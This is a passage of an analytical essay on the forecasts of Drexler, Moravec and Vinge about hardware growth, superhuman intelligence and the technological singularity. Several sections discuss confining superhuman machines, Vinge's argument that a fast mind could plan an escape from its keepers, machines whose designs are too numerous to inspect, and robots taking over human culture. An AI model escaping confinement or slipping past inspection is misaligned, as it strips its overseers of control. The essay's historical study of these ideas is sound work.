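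The speed estimate also doesn't address how to write the software, and it assumes a separate circuit for every synapse. Today's AI chips keep a model's connections in memory and must fetch billions of them for each word. Language models commonly write several dozen words a second, while a fast typist writes one or two, so the models are closer to fifty times faster than a million times faster.

### Limits as a guide to the future

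Vinge had written in *Omni* that the world after the transition would be beyond human understanding, but Drexler thought people could know some important things about it. He argued that nobody can predict a scientific discovery, because anyone who knew its content would already have made it. But an engineer can describe a machine that nobody yet has the tools to build, and can show from known physics that it would work.

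Drexler later called this exploratory engineering, and Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduces his favourite example. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large spacecraft, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of aluminium structures. They concluded that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

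Reaching orbit requires a total change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air, and a good chemical rocket expels its exhaust at about 3 kilometres a second. The ratio of the rocket's full weight to its empty weight must then be exp(9.4/3), or about 23. Fuel would make up 96 per cent of a single-stage rocket, which leaves almost nothing for tanks, engines and cargo. With two stages that each provide half the speed, the ratio for each is about 4.8 and the fuel share is 79 per cent. Such a rocket is difficult but possible to build, and this short calculation could be done decades before Sputnik.

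In *Drexler's Law*, Drexler writes, "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." *Engines* applies this to the assemblers it proposes, and Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's warning that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from a later book that he co-wrote, admits that learned people have often mistaken the limits of their own technology for the limits of the possible, as when they dismissed flight and then flight to the Moon. It still predicts that the speed of light and the law of gravity will constrain every future civilisation.

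Drexler therefore had both a lower and an upper bound on what a future technology can do. Exploratory engineering establishes the lower bound and physics the upper, and what people eventually build must lie between them. Greater intelligence does not change either bound, but only makes the technology arrive sooner.

I think this is the best answer anyone gave in the 1980s to the claim that foresight ends, but it answers only part of that claim. A careful reader of the rocket equation in 1910 could have known that people could reach the Moon, but not that twelve men would walk on it and that the visits would then stop for half a century. The survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* had the same difficulty, since they could not have used a correct list of possible machines to work out what their successors wanted.

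### The sealed laboratory

Drexler proposed doing the early work inside sealed assembler laboratories because a self-copying machine could do enormous damage if it escaped. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the same later book, explains why this might be practical. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall several kilometres thick to a person. A researcher could build anything inside and destroy it with a tiny amount of heat, and only information could leave the laboratory.

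Drexler wanted to confine superhuman machines as well as assemblers, so that people could examine the machines' results before using them. Confinement works less well for these machines than for assemblers, which are dangerous only if they escape. A designing machine has to send out information to be useful, and that information could itself be dangerous. Vinge later objected that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to work out advice that would free it.

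Inspecting the machine's designs would be a problem even if it did not try to deceive anyone, because there would be so many. Drexler's block of sapphire, doing a year of engineering every ten seconds, would produce 8,640 engineer-years of designs a day. People can sometimes check an answer much faster than they can find one, as with a mathematical proof written for a computer to verify. Few machine designs come in that form, so the inspectors would need help from other machines and would have to trust those machines.

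### Forty years without an assembler

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2017 chemists in Manchester reported a molecular arm that could make any of four products on command. Drexler had expected the work to begin with designed proteins, and biologists now routinely design new proteins with the help of AI programs. The later steps, in which protein machines would build sturdier machines that could eventually build almost anything, have not happened.

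The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of carbon-60. In 2001 he argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around a single reaction and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler answered that living cells already put molecules together under instruction. They do, so some kind of molecular assembly works, but this does not show that a dry, rigid, programmable factory would work, and the startling speeds depended on such a factory. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on a 2015 conversation, *Engines* used a less conservative standard of proof than Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems*.

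AI has so far developed without assemblers. Programs do a growing share of software design, where building and testing take minutes, but they have sped up physical engineering much less. That fits Drexler's reasoning about the two halves of a project, although he expected both to speed up.

### Moravec's graph

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) plotted on a logarithmic scale how much computing power a dollar could buy from 1900 onwards, beginning with hand-operated calculators.

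Moravec needed a common unit to compare an adding machine with a supercomputer. He took one from Claude Shannon's information theory, in which a message carries more information the less predictable it is, and treated each instruction that a machine carries out as a message. A program that keeps adding one to the same number does almost no useful work by this measure, however fast it runs, because anyone can predict the result.

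Moravec found that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, which is 41 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. The growth had continued through mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he assumed it would go on.

William Nordhaus, the economist who looked for signs of a singularity in productivity figures, checked the history independently. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* confirms the size of the rise, putting the improvement over manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, but finds a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put the gain over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold.

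Moravec's own later figures also weaken the case for the early part of the trend. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, a caption to an updated graph, Moravec (1998) gives a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940. That is half the pace he had described for the century as a whole, though still far more than Nordhaus allows. So in 1988 Moravec was projecting another forty years from a trend that was dependable for about forty.

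The updated graph bends upwards. Moravec reported that the time needed for a thousandfold gain had dropped from twenty years to ten, which means a doubling every year. If the doubling time fell from two years around 1960 to one year in the mid-1990s, a straight line through those points reaches zero around 2030, when growth would become infinite. The acceleration did not last. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that performance per dollar of the AI chips sold since 2023 has risen by about 49 per cent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier estimate from the same institute, Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, was lower. Moravec's 1988 rate of 41 per cent lies between the two.

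### From the retina to the brain

To predict when hardware would reach human level, Moravec also needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and computer vision programs did a similar job, detecting edges and movement. The steps below follow Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) for the retina and his 1988 book for the rest.

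1. The retina makes about a million detections in each image and handles about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 operations a second.
2. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec settled on 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10^9 × 10^4 = 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain.
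3. At the historical rate of improvement, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030.

The two dates are consistent. The supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as the personal computer, and at a thousandfold gain every twenty years, a 10,000-fold gain takes about 27 years. Subtracting 27 years from 2030 gives 2003.

Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, printed in the same NASA volume as Vinge's 1993 essay, put the requirement at ten thousand Cray-2 supercomputers, each of which cost more than Solomonoff's $10 million.

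The second step is the weakest. Moravec himself called it a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology, used the same method but was more open about the range. In *Brain limits*, he starts with 10^10 operations a second for the retina and multiplies by 100 to 10,000, depending on which count of the brain's neurons is right. This gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second for the brain.

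By then he had raised his estimate tenfold for the second time, to 10^14. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so he now scaled by volume and used the full factor of 100,000.

| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations a second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
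| 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | About 2025 for $1,000 |

(The first row comes from Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He says there that he reached the 1988 figure by counting neurons, but a count alone would have given only 10^12.)

At Moravec's rate of progress, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about seven years or less. But his method also assumes that an efficient program can do the work of a large group of neurons without copying each one. In a 1998 paper from the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he calculated that his revised figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. If the details of individual neurons matter, the estimate is much too low.

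### The hardware came early

The predicted supercomputer was built on time. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations a second.

The $1,000 version came well ahead of schedule. Graphics cards for video games passed 10^13 operations a second in 2017, at less than $1,000. Epoch AI's average for AI chips at the end of 2025 was 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar. Dividing by 16 for 16-bit arithmetic gives about 9 × 10^13 operations a second for $1,000, about nine times the 1988 requirement and just short of the revised requirement of 10^14. On Epoch AI's trend, $1,000 would have bought 10^14 by the spring of 2026. Adjusting for inflation would improve the result further, since $1,000 in 1988 was worth about $2,700 in 2025.

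These are peak speeds for the chips alone, and a buyer would have to pay for a whole data-centre processor, not a thirtieth of one. Even so, the forecast is remarkably good for one made 38 years ahead, and far better than any Stine made from his curves.

### Did intelligence follow?

Moravec believed that the rate of progress in AI depended on computing power. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford and a founder of the field, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI lacked the necessary theory. Solomonoff held much the same view. Moravec replied that the computers available to AI researchers had been stuck at about a million operations a second for decades, so AI had never had a fair chance.

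Moravec was interested in the $1,000 machine because he thought a supercomputer with the power of one brain would be too valuable to use for imitating one person when, as he wrote in the 1998 paper, "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He expected progress once researchers could afford to experiment.

The graph measures only the price of calculation, so Moravec needed a separate argument for this part of the forecast, which he took from evolution. Animals acquired perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning very recently. He inferred that perception was the hard part, and that robots would have to acquire it in stages. *The Universal Robot* predicts that robots will have the abilities of a reptile by about 2010, learn like a small mammal by 2020, picture the world like a monkey by 2030 and reason like people by 2040.

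The book put human equivalence about forty years away, or around 2028. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Robot Books asked him why human equivalence was still forty years away a decade later. He answered that the date for the hardware had moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025, but that he had become conservative and was allowing ten years for each stage. He added that younger developers might need less than thirty years. His forecast for the hardware had moved earlier while his forecast for human equivalence had moved later, so one could not have followed from the other.

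With two years left before 2028, AI systems write software and do research-level mathematics, but no robot can be trusted with ordinary housework. Moravec was right that reasoning would be easier for machines than moving about a kitchen, but wrong to think that general knowledge of the world would have to come through robots first. Language models learned much of it from text, without going through the reptile-like and monkey-like stages of robot development.

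Events have favoured Moravec in his dispute with McCarthy, since the methods behind language models needed enormous computing power to work well. But they needed it mainly for training, and his estimate covered only running a finished mind. Training a leading model takes more than 10^26 operations. The personal computer he predicted for 2030, which would do 10^13 operations a second, would need over 300,000 years to perform them.

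Better software has also brought progress that his graph could not show. Thompson (2025) finds in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests has been falling five- to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, chips that improve by 49 per cent a year would account for between a sixth and a quarter of that fall. Better algorithms and competition between companies explain much of the rest.

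### What lies past human level

Drexler expected that once machines could design better machines and assemblers could build them, many technologies would advance rapidly to the limits set by natural law and then stop. On a graph, this is an S-curve with a very steep middle. The rise would look almost vertical to the people living through it, but it would level off, and Drexler thought that known physics was already enough to estimate roughly where. He was much less sure that people would survive the transition.

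Moravec expected intelligent robots to take over human culture, which in his account had been growing outside human bodies for thousands of years and could then continue without them. He wrote of a "postbiological" future in which cultural change has swept humanity away and its artificial offspring have replaced it. He was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. The line on his graph continues at the same slope past the human level, which he had marked there himself.

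Moravec came closer than Drexler to the idea of a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen. He wrote that a postbiological world would differ from ours as much as living things differ from the lifeless chemistry that came before them. In *The Universal Robot* he imagines people staring at their "ultra-intelligent progeny" while the machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. But he still predicted that industry would move into space and that the Earth would become a nature preserve that the machines would pay for.

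Moravec proposed surgery as an alternative for people who disliked the preserve. A robot surgeon would replace the brain with a simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake. The new mind would have a speed control, and at a setting of 10,000 a friend's three-second remark would seem to the patient to last more than eight hours. To cope, the patient would soon alter the mind's capacity for boredom and then its memory, and friends would eventually complain that they were talking to a machine.

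## Vinge's 1993 essay, step by step

The patient in Moravec's imagined surgery first gets a faster mind, and then has to alter the mind itself to cope with the speed. Vinge treated a faster mind and an altered one as two kinds of superhuman intelligence, and thought most writers had concentrated on speed, the less important kind. He drew the distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium where Moravec also spoke.

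The symposium, VISION-21, took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about the science needed for exploring space over the next thousand years.

NASA printed the full essay in the proceedings, and Vinge put the same text on his university web page. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) is a shorter version published in the winter issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. It omits several asides and the abstract, which contains the famous line about the end of the human era. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint in an anthology, includes notes that he added to the shorter text in 2003. In some of these notes, he concedes more than he did in the original.

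### The five premises

Vinge did not number his premises, but the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence by four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.
2. Computer hardware is improving so steadily that one of these routes will probably succeed within thirty years.
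3. Once greater-than-human minds drive progress, progress will be much faster.
4. That progress will include the creation of still more intelligent minds, on shorter time scales.
5. People's existing models of the world will then fail, and "a new reality rules".

He added that if the event is possible at all, competition will bring it about.

Vinge gives evidence for the hardware trend and supports the claim about faster progress with a comparison to evolution, but much of the rest is assertion. He has "little doubt" that people who can build a machine equal to a human can soon build a better one. He says there "seems no reason why" progress would not include still more intelligent minds, which leaves it to sceptics to find a reason. He admits that he has "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the event.

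### Four routes that share a weakness

Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. Suppose each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by a given date. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 per cent. If all four succeed or fail together, it is only 30 per cent. Vinge wrote that the routes through computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware, and in 2003 he noted that the biological route does too, indirectly. Having four routes therefore helps little if hardware improves less than expected.

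It offers more protection against a failure to understand intelligence. Even if nobody works out how to build a mind from scratch, networks and interfaces can start from existing human minds.

The step from a human-level machine to a superhuman one needs more support than Vinge gave it. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from his book on the singularity, Damien Broderick asks what the builders of a human-level machine will make five months later, or what the machine will make. The answer could be "nothing much", because people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet found a way to build minds much better than their own.

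In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from 13 people, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the philosopher Max More, found human-level machines fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he met had the opposite doubt. He had partly answered More's doubt in the 1993 essay by noting that anyone with a human-level program could run it on a faster computer. But that would produce only a faster mind, which he did not think was the important kind of superintelligence.

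### The hardware estimates and the dates

Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec's *Mind Children*. Charles Platt, another science fiction writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable.

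He also reported the range of expert opinion at "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. According to the arts festival Ars Electronica (1993), Danny Hillis had helped to found the company in 1983 to build computers structured more like the brain. The workshop's participants agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does.

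Some of them gave the gap between brains and the largest computers of 1992 as a ratio, and most gave it in years. Moravec's rate of a thousandfold improvement every twenty years converts between the two.

| Participants | Improvement still needed | Date of parity at Moravec's rate |
|---|---|---|
| A minority | Up to 1,000-fold | By 2012 |
| The majority, who agreed with Moravec | About 30-fold to a millionfold | 2002 to 2032 |
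| Another minority | Up to 10 billionfold | As late as 2059 |

The highest estimate came from people who suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers believed. Vinge cites a 1991 paper that models the protein scaffolding inside each neuron as a computer.

Vinge's range is close to the majority's range for hardware alone. Yet he also wrote that the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software would take longer, a date after 2030 should not have surprised him. His range makes sense only if he expected hardware to match the brain in the earlier part of the majority's range, or expected one of the other routes to produce superhuman intelligence first. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes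 of Intelligence*, written at about the same time, Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's memory capacity in 2019, but warned that speed and memory would not be enough.

Vinge listed signs of an approaching singularity. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a shrinking elite did productive work and true technological unemployment arrived. Ideas would spread faster. He said his ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing and now took about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Critics of machine intelligence would continue to get good press as long as hardware remained weaker than a human brain. This last sign makes the forecast hard to test early, because someone who expected no singularity would also have expected the critics to do well.

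### Simulation instead of selection

Vinge's best argument is that machines would speed up progress by running simulations much faster than people can. Natural selection tests solutions only in the real world, so "the world acts as its own simulator". For example, an animal population gets thicker coats over many generations because those with thin coats die in cold winters. People can imagine the winter beforehand and make a coat in an afternoon. Vinge estimates that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines' faster simulations would put them as far ahead of people as people are ahead of other animals.

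Suppose natural selection needs 10,000 years to solve some problem. If people can solve it a thousand times faster, they need ten years, and minds a thousand times faster than people need less than four days.

The weak point in Vinge's comparison is that a simulation is only as good as the model behind it. A real winter exposes a coat to every winter condition, including those nobody thought to model. Better models require experiments, and faster thinking does not shorten these any more than it shortens the building and testing of Drexler's designs. During the symposium's panel discussion, Moravec said that machines, too, would need to learn from the physical world. Vinge's comparison works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can test most ideas entirely by computation.

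The human example also gives little support for a sudden change. People with brains much like ours lived for roughly 200,000 years before progress became fast, because superior intelligence was not enough without farming, writing and large populations. A defender of Vinge could answer that machines would not have to repeat this history, because they would start with everything people had already written down.

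Vinge's next premise is that each new kind of mind would soon produce a better one. This raises the same problem of diminishing returns as Good's intelligence explosion. The panel's moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked Vinge a more basic question: how can an intelligent being design something more intelligent than itself?

Vinge answered that "design" was too strong a word. If it means understanding the result as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet, nobody can do it. But programmers were already starting to let their tools generate partial solutions, and they could keep the ones that worked well and build on them without understanding every step. He added that parents do not fully understand their children either.

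Moravec supported him with an example from robotics. In the 1970s programmers wrote vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 the best programs had thousands of settings, and another program adjusted them by trying variations and measuring the results. Developers train today's large AI models on the same general principle, with billions of settings.

This removes the logical objection, since trial and error can produce something better than its maker. But it makes Vinge's shorter time scales less certain, because trials take time and computing power. It also means the makers of a superhuman mind might not know what they had made. Vinge thought the decisive step would probably surprise the researchers, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

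### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge called a mind that works like a human one but runs faster "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would be of a higher kind, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. To show the difference, he asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours, but it would still not discover geometry.

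Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. His claim that existing models would fail depends on the strong kind. People can roughly imagine a society whose engineers work a million times faster, as Drexler did with his block of sapphire, but not a mind as far beyond their own as theirs is beyond a dog's.

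The symposium panel argued over whether the distinction is real. Moravec held that a mind like ours but faster would be smarter, because it could solve larger problems in the time available. Landis objected that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity, not for his speed, and would still be impressed if it had taken him fifty years. Myron Krueger, a virtual reality pioneer on the panel, replied that Einstein had discovered it faster than anybody else.

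Speed is enough for any problem that a human could eventually solve. Strong superhumanity matters only if some problems or ideas would stay beyond human reach forever, and the dog example does not prove that people have such limits. Unlike dogs, people can write things down, reason about abstractions and follow instructions they did not invent. Human intelligence may therefore have crossed a threshold after which more time, paper and helpers are enough to understand almost anything, at least in outline.

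Hanson made this objection in 1998. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against it, though he still leaned intuitively towards the view that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a person's, but an enormous amount of unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it produced would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much easier to defend than the claim that existing models would fail completely, and it implies that long-range forecasts would be less reliable but not worthless.

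An aside in the full essay makes the distinction between the two kinds of mind less sharp. If somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, Vinge wrote, "we might see something different". A fast human-level mind could study its own workings and do the rewiring itself. A weakly superhuman mind might then quickly become strongly superhuman, as happens to Moravec's patient. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits the aside, so the distinction looks more absolute there than Vinge seems to have thought it was.

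### How the singularity could fail to happen

Unlike Good, Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. He suggested that brains might do vastly more computing than expected, or that Roger Penrose or John Searle might be right to deny that computers could have minds.

Searle, a philosopher, had published his "Chinese room" argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he uses the rules to produce answers good enough to convince a native speaker that he knows Chinese, though he still doesn't understand any of it. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

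Vinge does not answer Searle directly. He mentions that the workshop participants mostly disagreed with Searle, as the workshop's title would suggest, and recommends a critique printed with the argument in a later anthology. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland give a fuller reply. They agree that traditional symbol-handling programs are unlikely to be conscious, but think that machines organised more like brains might be. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.

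Vinge could have replied more simply that the man in Searle's room gives correct answers without understanding Chinese. If a machine could likewise design better machines without understanding anything, progress would still speed up. Searle's argument challenges the idea that such a machine would be "awake", and by using that word, Vinge made his case look more vulnerable than it was.

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, raised a more serious threat in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), because he argued that there are things computers cannot do. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough to express arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they must be doing something that no set of rules captures. He suggested that it involves physics nobody yet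 understands. The usual reply is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians cannot be certain that the rules governing their own thinking, if there are any, are consistent.

Even if Penrose was right, two of Vinge's routes, interfaces and biology, would remain open. Both start with human brains, which already have whatever Penrose thought computers lacked. Vinge conceded too much when he wrote that there might never be a singularity if either critic was correct.

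Vinge expected that in such a world hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chips were becoming too complicated for people to design. The trend could continue only if machines took over more of the design work. This makes the trend weaker evidence for thinking machines, because its later part already depends on machines doing some of the thinking. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up". They would probably regard this period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge compared this to Stent's forecast, and noted that Stent had said transhuman intelligence would overturn it.

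In his 2003 notes, Vinge said the essay had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that hardware might become powerful enough while programmers remained unable to organise it. He summed this up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only linear progress in what software could do.

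In his 1998 reply to More, Vinge also suggested judging the likelihood of a singularity by how programming developed. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programming remained exact, step-by-step engineering. If programmers turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he would bet on the singularity, and he thought that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals.

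### Competition, confinement and built-in rules

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, work toward it would continue. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else will get it first.

History partly supports him. After most governments agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. But agreements can still change the outcome. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. Competition explains why work would continue, but not why it would succeed by 2030. A ban that delayed the event by thirty years would not refute Vinge, but it would matter a great deal to people living at the time.

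This claim is also in tension with his belief that nobody could control a superhuman machine. If both sides in a race expected the winner to lose control, winning would bring no advantage, and each would have a reason to stop. The best answer is that each step before the last one brings an advantage, and if Vinge was right that the decisive step would surprise even the researchers, nobody would know when to stop. Krueger described the situation to the panel as a "competition to get to this place you don't want to go".

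Vinge doubted both of the usual proposals for keeping control. Against Drexler's plan of confinement, he asked readers to imagine themselves as a prisoner locked in a house. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the keepers could spend ten years planning an escape while about five minutes passed for them.

The comparison assumes that the machine wants to leave, as a human prisoner would, but Drexler's design programs might not. Vinge's comments to the panel partly answer this objection, because he thought the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive to make them competitive. The keepers could also run the machine slowly, use it rarely or ask it only narrow questions. Each of these precautions would make it less useful, so how cautious people could be would depend on what their rivals were doing.

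Vinge used the same reasoning against building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, though he admitted that he found Asimov's dream a wonderful one. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version. That does not follow for every rule. Good brakes let people drive faster, and a business may prefer a reliable machine to a cleverer one that might not do what it should. Vinge's argument is strongest where one party gains from breaking a rule and everyone suffers the harm.

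Vinge thought that if control failed, human extinction was possible but perhaps not the worst outcome. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components in larger ones. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human but have a single-minded devotion to their task that today "would put them in a mental hospital". He took some comfort from a rule he remembered from Good, though he could never find the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He said most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to see what a superior mind would gain by following it.

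In the original essay Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche that people could not prevent, though they might influence how it started. In 2003 he added that their chance of doing so would depend on the speed of the transition to superhuman control, which would take a few hundred hours in a "hard takeoff" and decades or more in a "soft takeoff". Planning was much more likely to work in a soft takeoff. The worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race, when two countries might hand over all judgement to their machines in the last few hours. General Pederson faced an early version of this choice in "Bookworm, Run!".

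### The case for amplifying people

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) might offer a safer route. He argued that it was also very likely easier than building a separate artificial mind, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people, and improving a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

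Much of the essay is a list of projects. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and artists to work with machines as partners. He thought office networks should make a group more effective than its members, with rules of order that kept people's expertise separate from their egos. He considered the internet badly underrated, and in the full essay he suggested that it might bring about the singularity before anything else on the list did.

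Vinge was more cautious about connecting computers directly to the brain. A link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had lost their speech after a stroke, and surgeons might not have to place it very precisely. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need a huge number of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed understanding of vision. Adding such a link without giving up normal sight would be harder still. He suggested experiments in which animal embryos would develop with the connection already in place. He expected no early success from these experiments and did not discuss whether anyone should do them.

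The argument that IA is easier has a serious weakness, because a human brain may be a good starting point but is difficult to modify. Nobody can copy it, run it faster or undo a failed change. As the machines improve, the human member of a team is also likely to become the slowest part, and contributes only what the machines still lack. When Landis suggested to the panel that computers might be most useful for enhancing human intelligence, Krueger replied that this might be an intermediate stage, and Moravec agreed.

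Vinge also ended up doubting that IA was safer. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, and an amplified person would keep those instincts. A mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one "based on fang and talon". Even the more equal version, in which the internet wakes up together with everyone on it, struck some people as a nightmare. Vinge was certain only that IA might give people more options.

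### Selves that merge and grow

Vinge closed by supposing that everything goes well. People become their own successors, those who decline to change are treated kindly, and everyone can live as long as the universe lasts. He thought even this outcome would contradict some of people's deepest ideas about what they are.

Vinge argued that a mind that never grows could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To avoid this, it would have to keep growing until it had little in common with the person who had wanted to live for ever. The few thousand years are a guess, and someone who forgot enough might enjoy the same pleasures indefinitely. The point about growth is harder to dispute, because a being that remembered a million years of life would need a much larger memory than a human brain, and its first eighty years would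 make up less than a ten-thousandth of its experience.

The boundaries between minds might also disappear. People exchange thoughts mainly through speech, which carries roughly 40 bits of information a second. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at any rate they chose, including far faster than speech. They could then copy parts of themselves, merge with others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. The brain gives this idea some support. Its two halves communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres, and together they make one person. After surgeons cut those fibres to treat severe epilepsy, each half can sometimes act on information the other lacks.

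In a 1996 essay attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge looked for models in nature and business. Very different bacteria exchange genes, so a useful solution can survive even when the bacteria that first had it lose out. Companies merge and split, and a failed firm's knowledge can survive in its competitors. He imagined a world where minds worked the same way, joining to solve a very hard problem and then splitting into "smaller souls", and where losing a competition would not have to mean dying.

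Minds would also have reasons to stay separate, just as many companies have stayed separate despite being free to merge for centuries. A merger exposes each mind to the other's errors and hidden motives, and minds with different goals might rather bargain than merge.

Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with slow connections between them. He still thought some form of ethics would apply, perhaps with rules for distinguishing self from other by the speed of the connection. His point holds for the parts of morality that depend on knowing who is who, such as promises, property and punishment, but not for suffering. He imagined human-like minds processing signals for a larger one, and if one of them were in pain, that would be bad no matter where anyone drew the line between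 it and the larger mind.

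## How Vinge's account differs from the picture of rising curves

In his 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Ulam's recollection of the talk with von Neumann, which contained the earliest use of "singularity" for technical progress that Vinge knew of. But Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

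Vinge (2005) kept to this distinction in slides for a later conference talk, where he compared the singularity with several other upheavals. His list included the printing press, agriculture, fire and Ulam's idea, which Vinge summarised as progress too complex and rapid to understand. He thought the closest comparison might be with the rise of humankind among the animals.

The 1993 essay does not clearly separate superhuman intelligence from runaway progress. In the passage on how the singularity might fail to happen, Vinge calls "the intellectual runaway" its essence, even though a superhuman mind could exist without any runaway. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the claim that progress would become almost vertical from the claim that superintelligence would exist. Vinge replied that near-vertical progress was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

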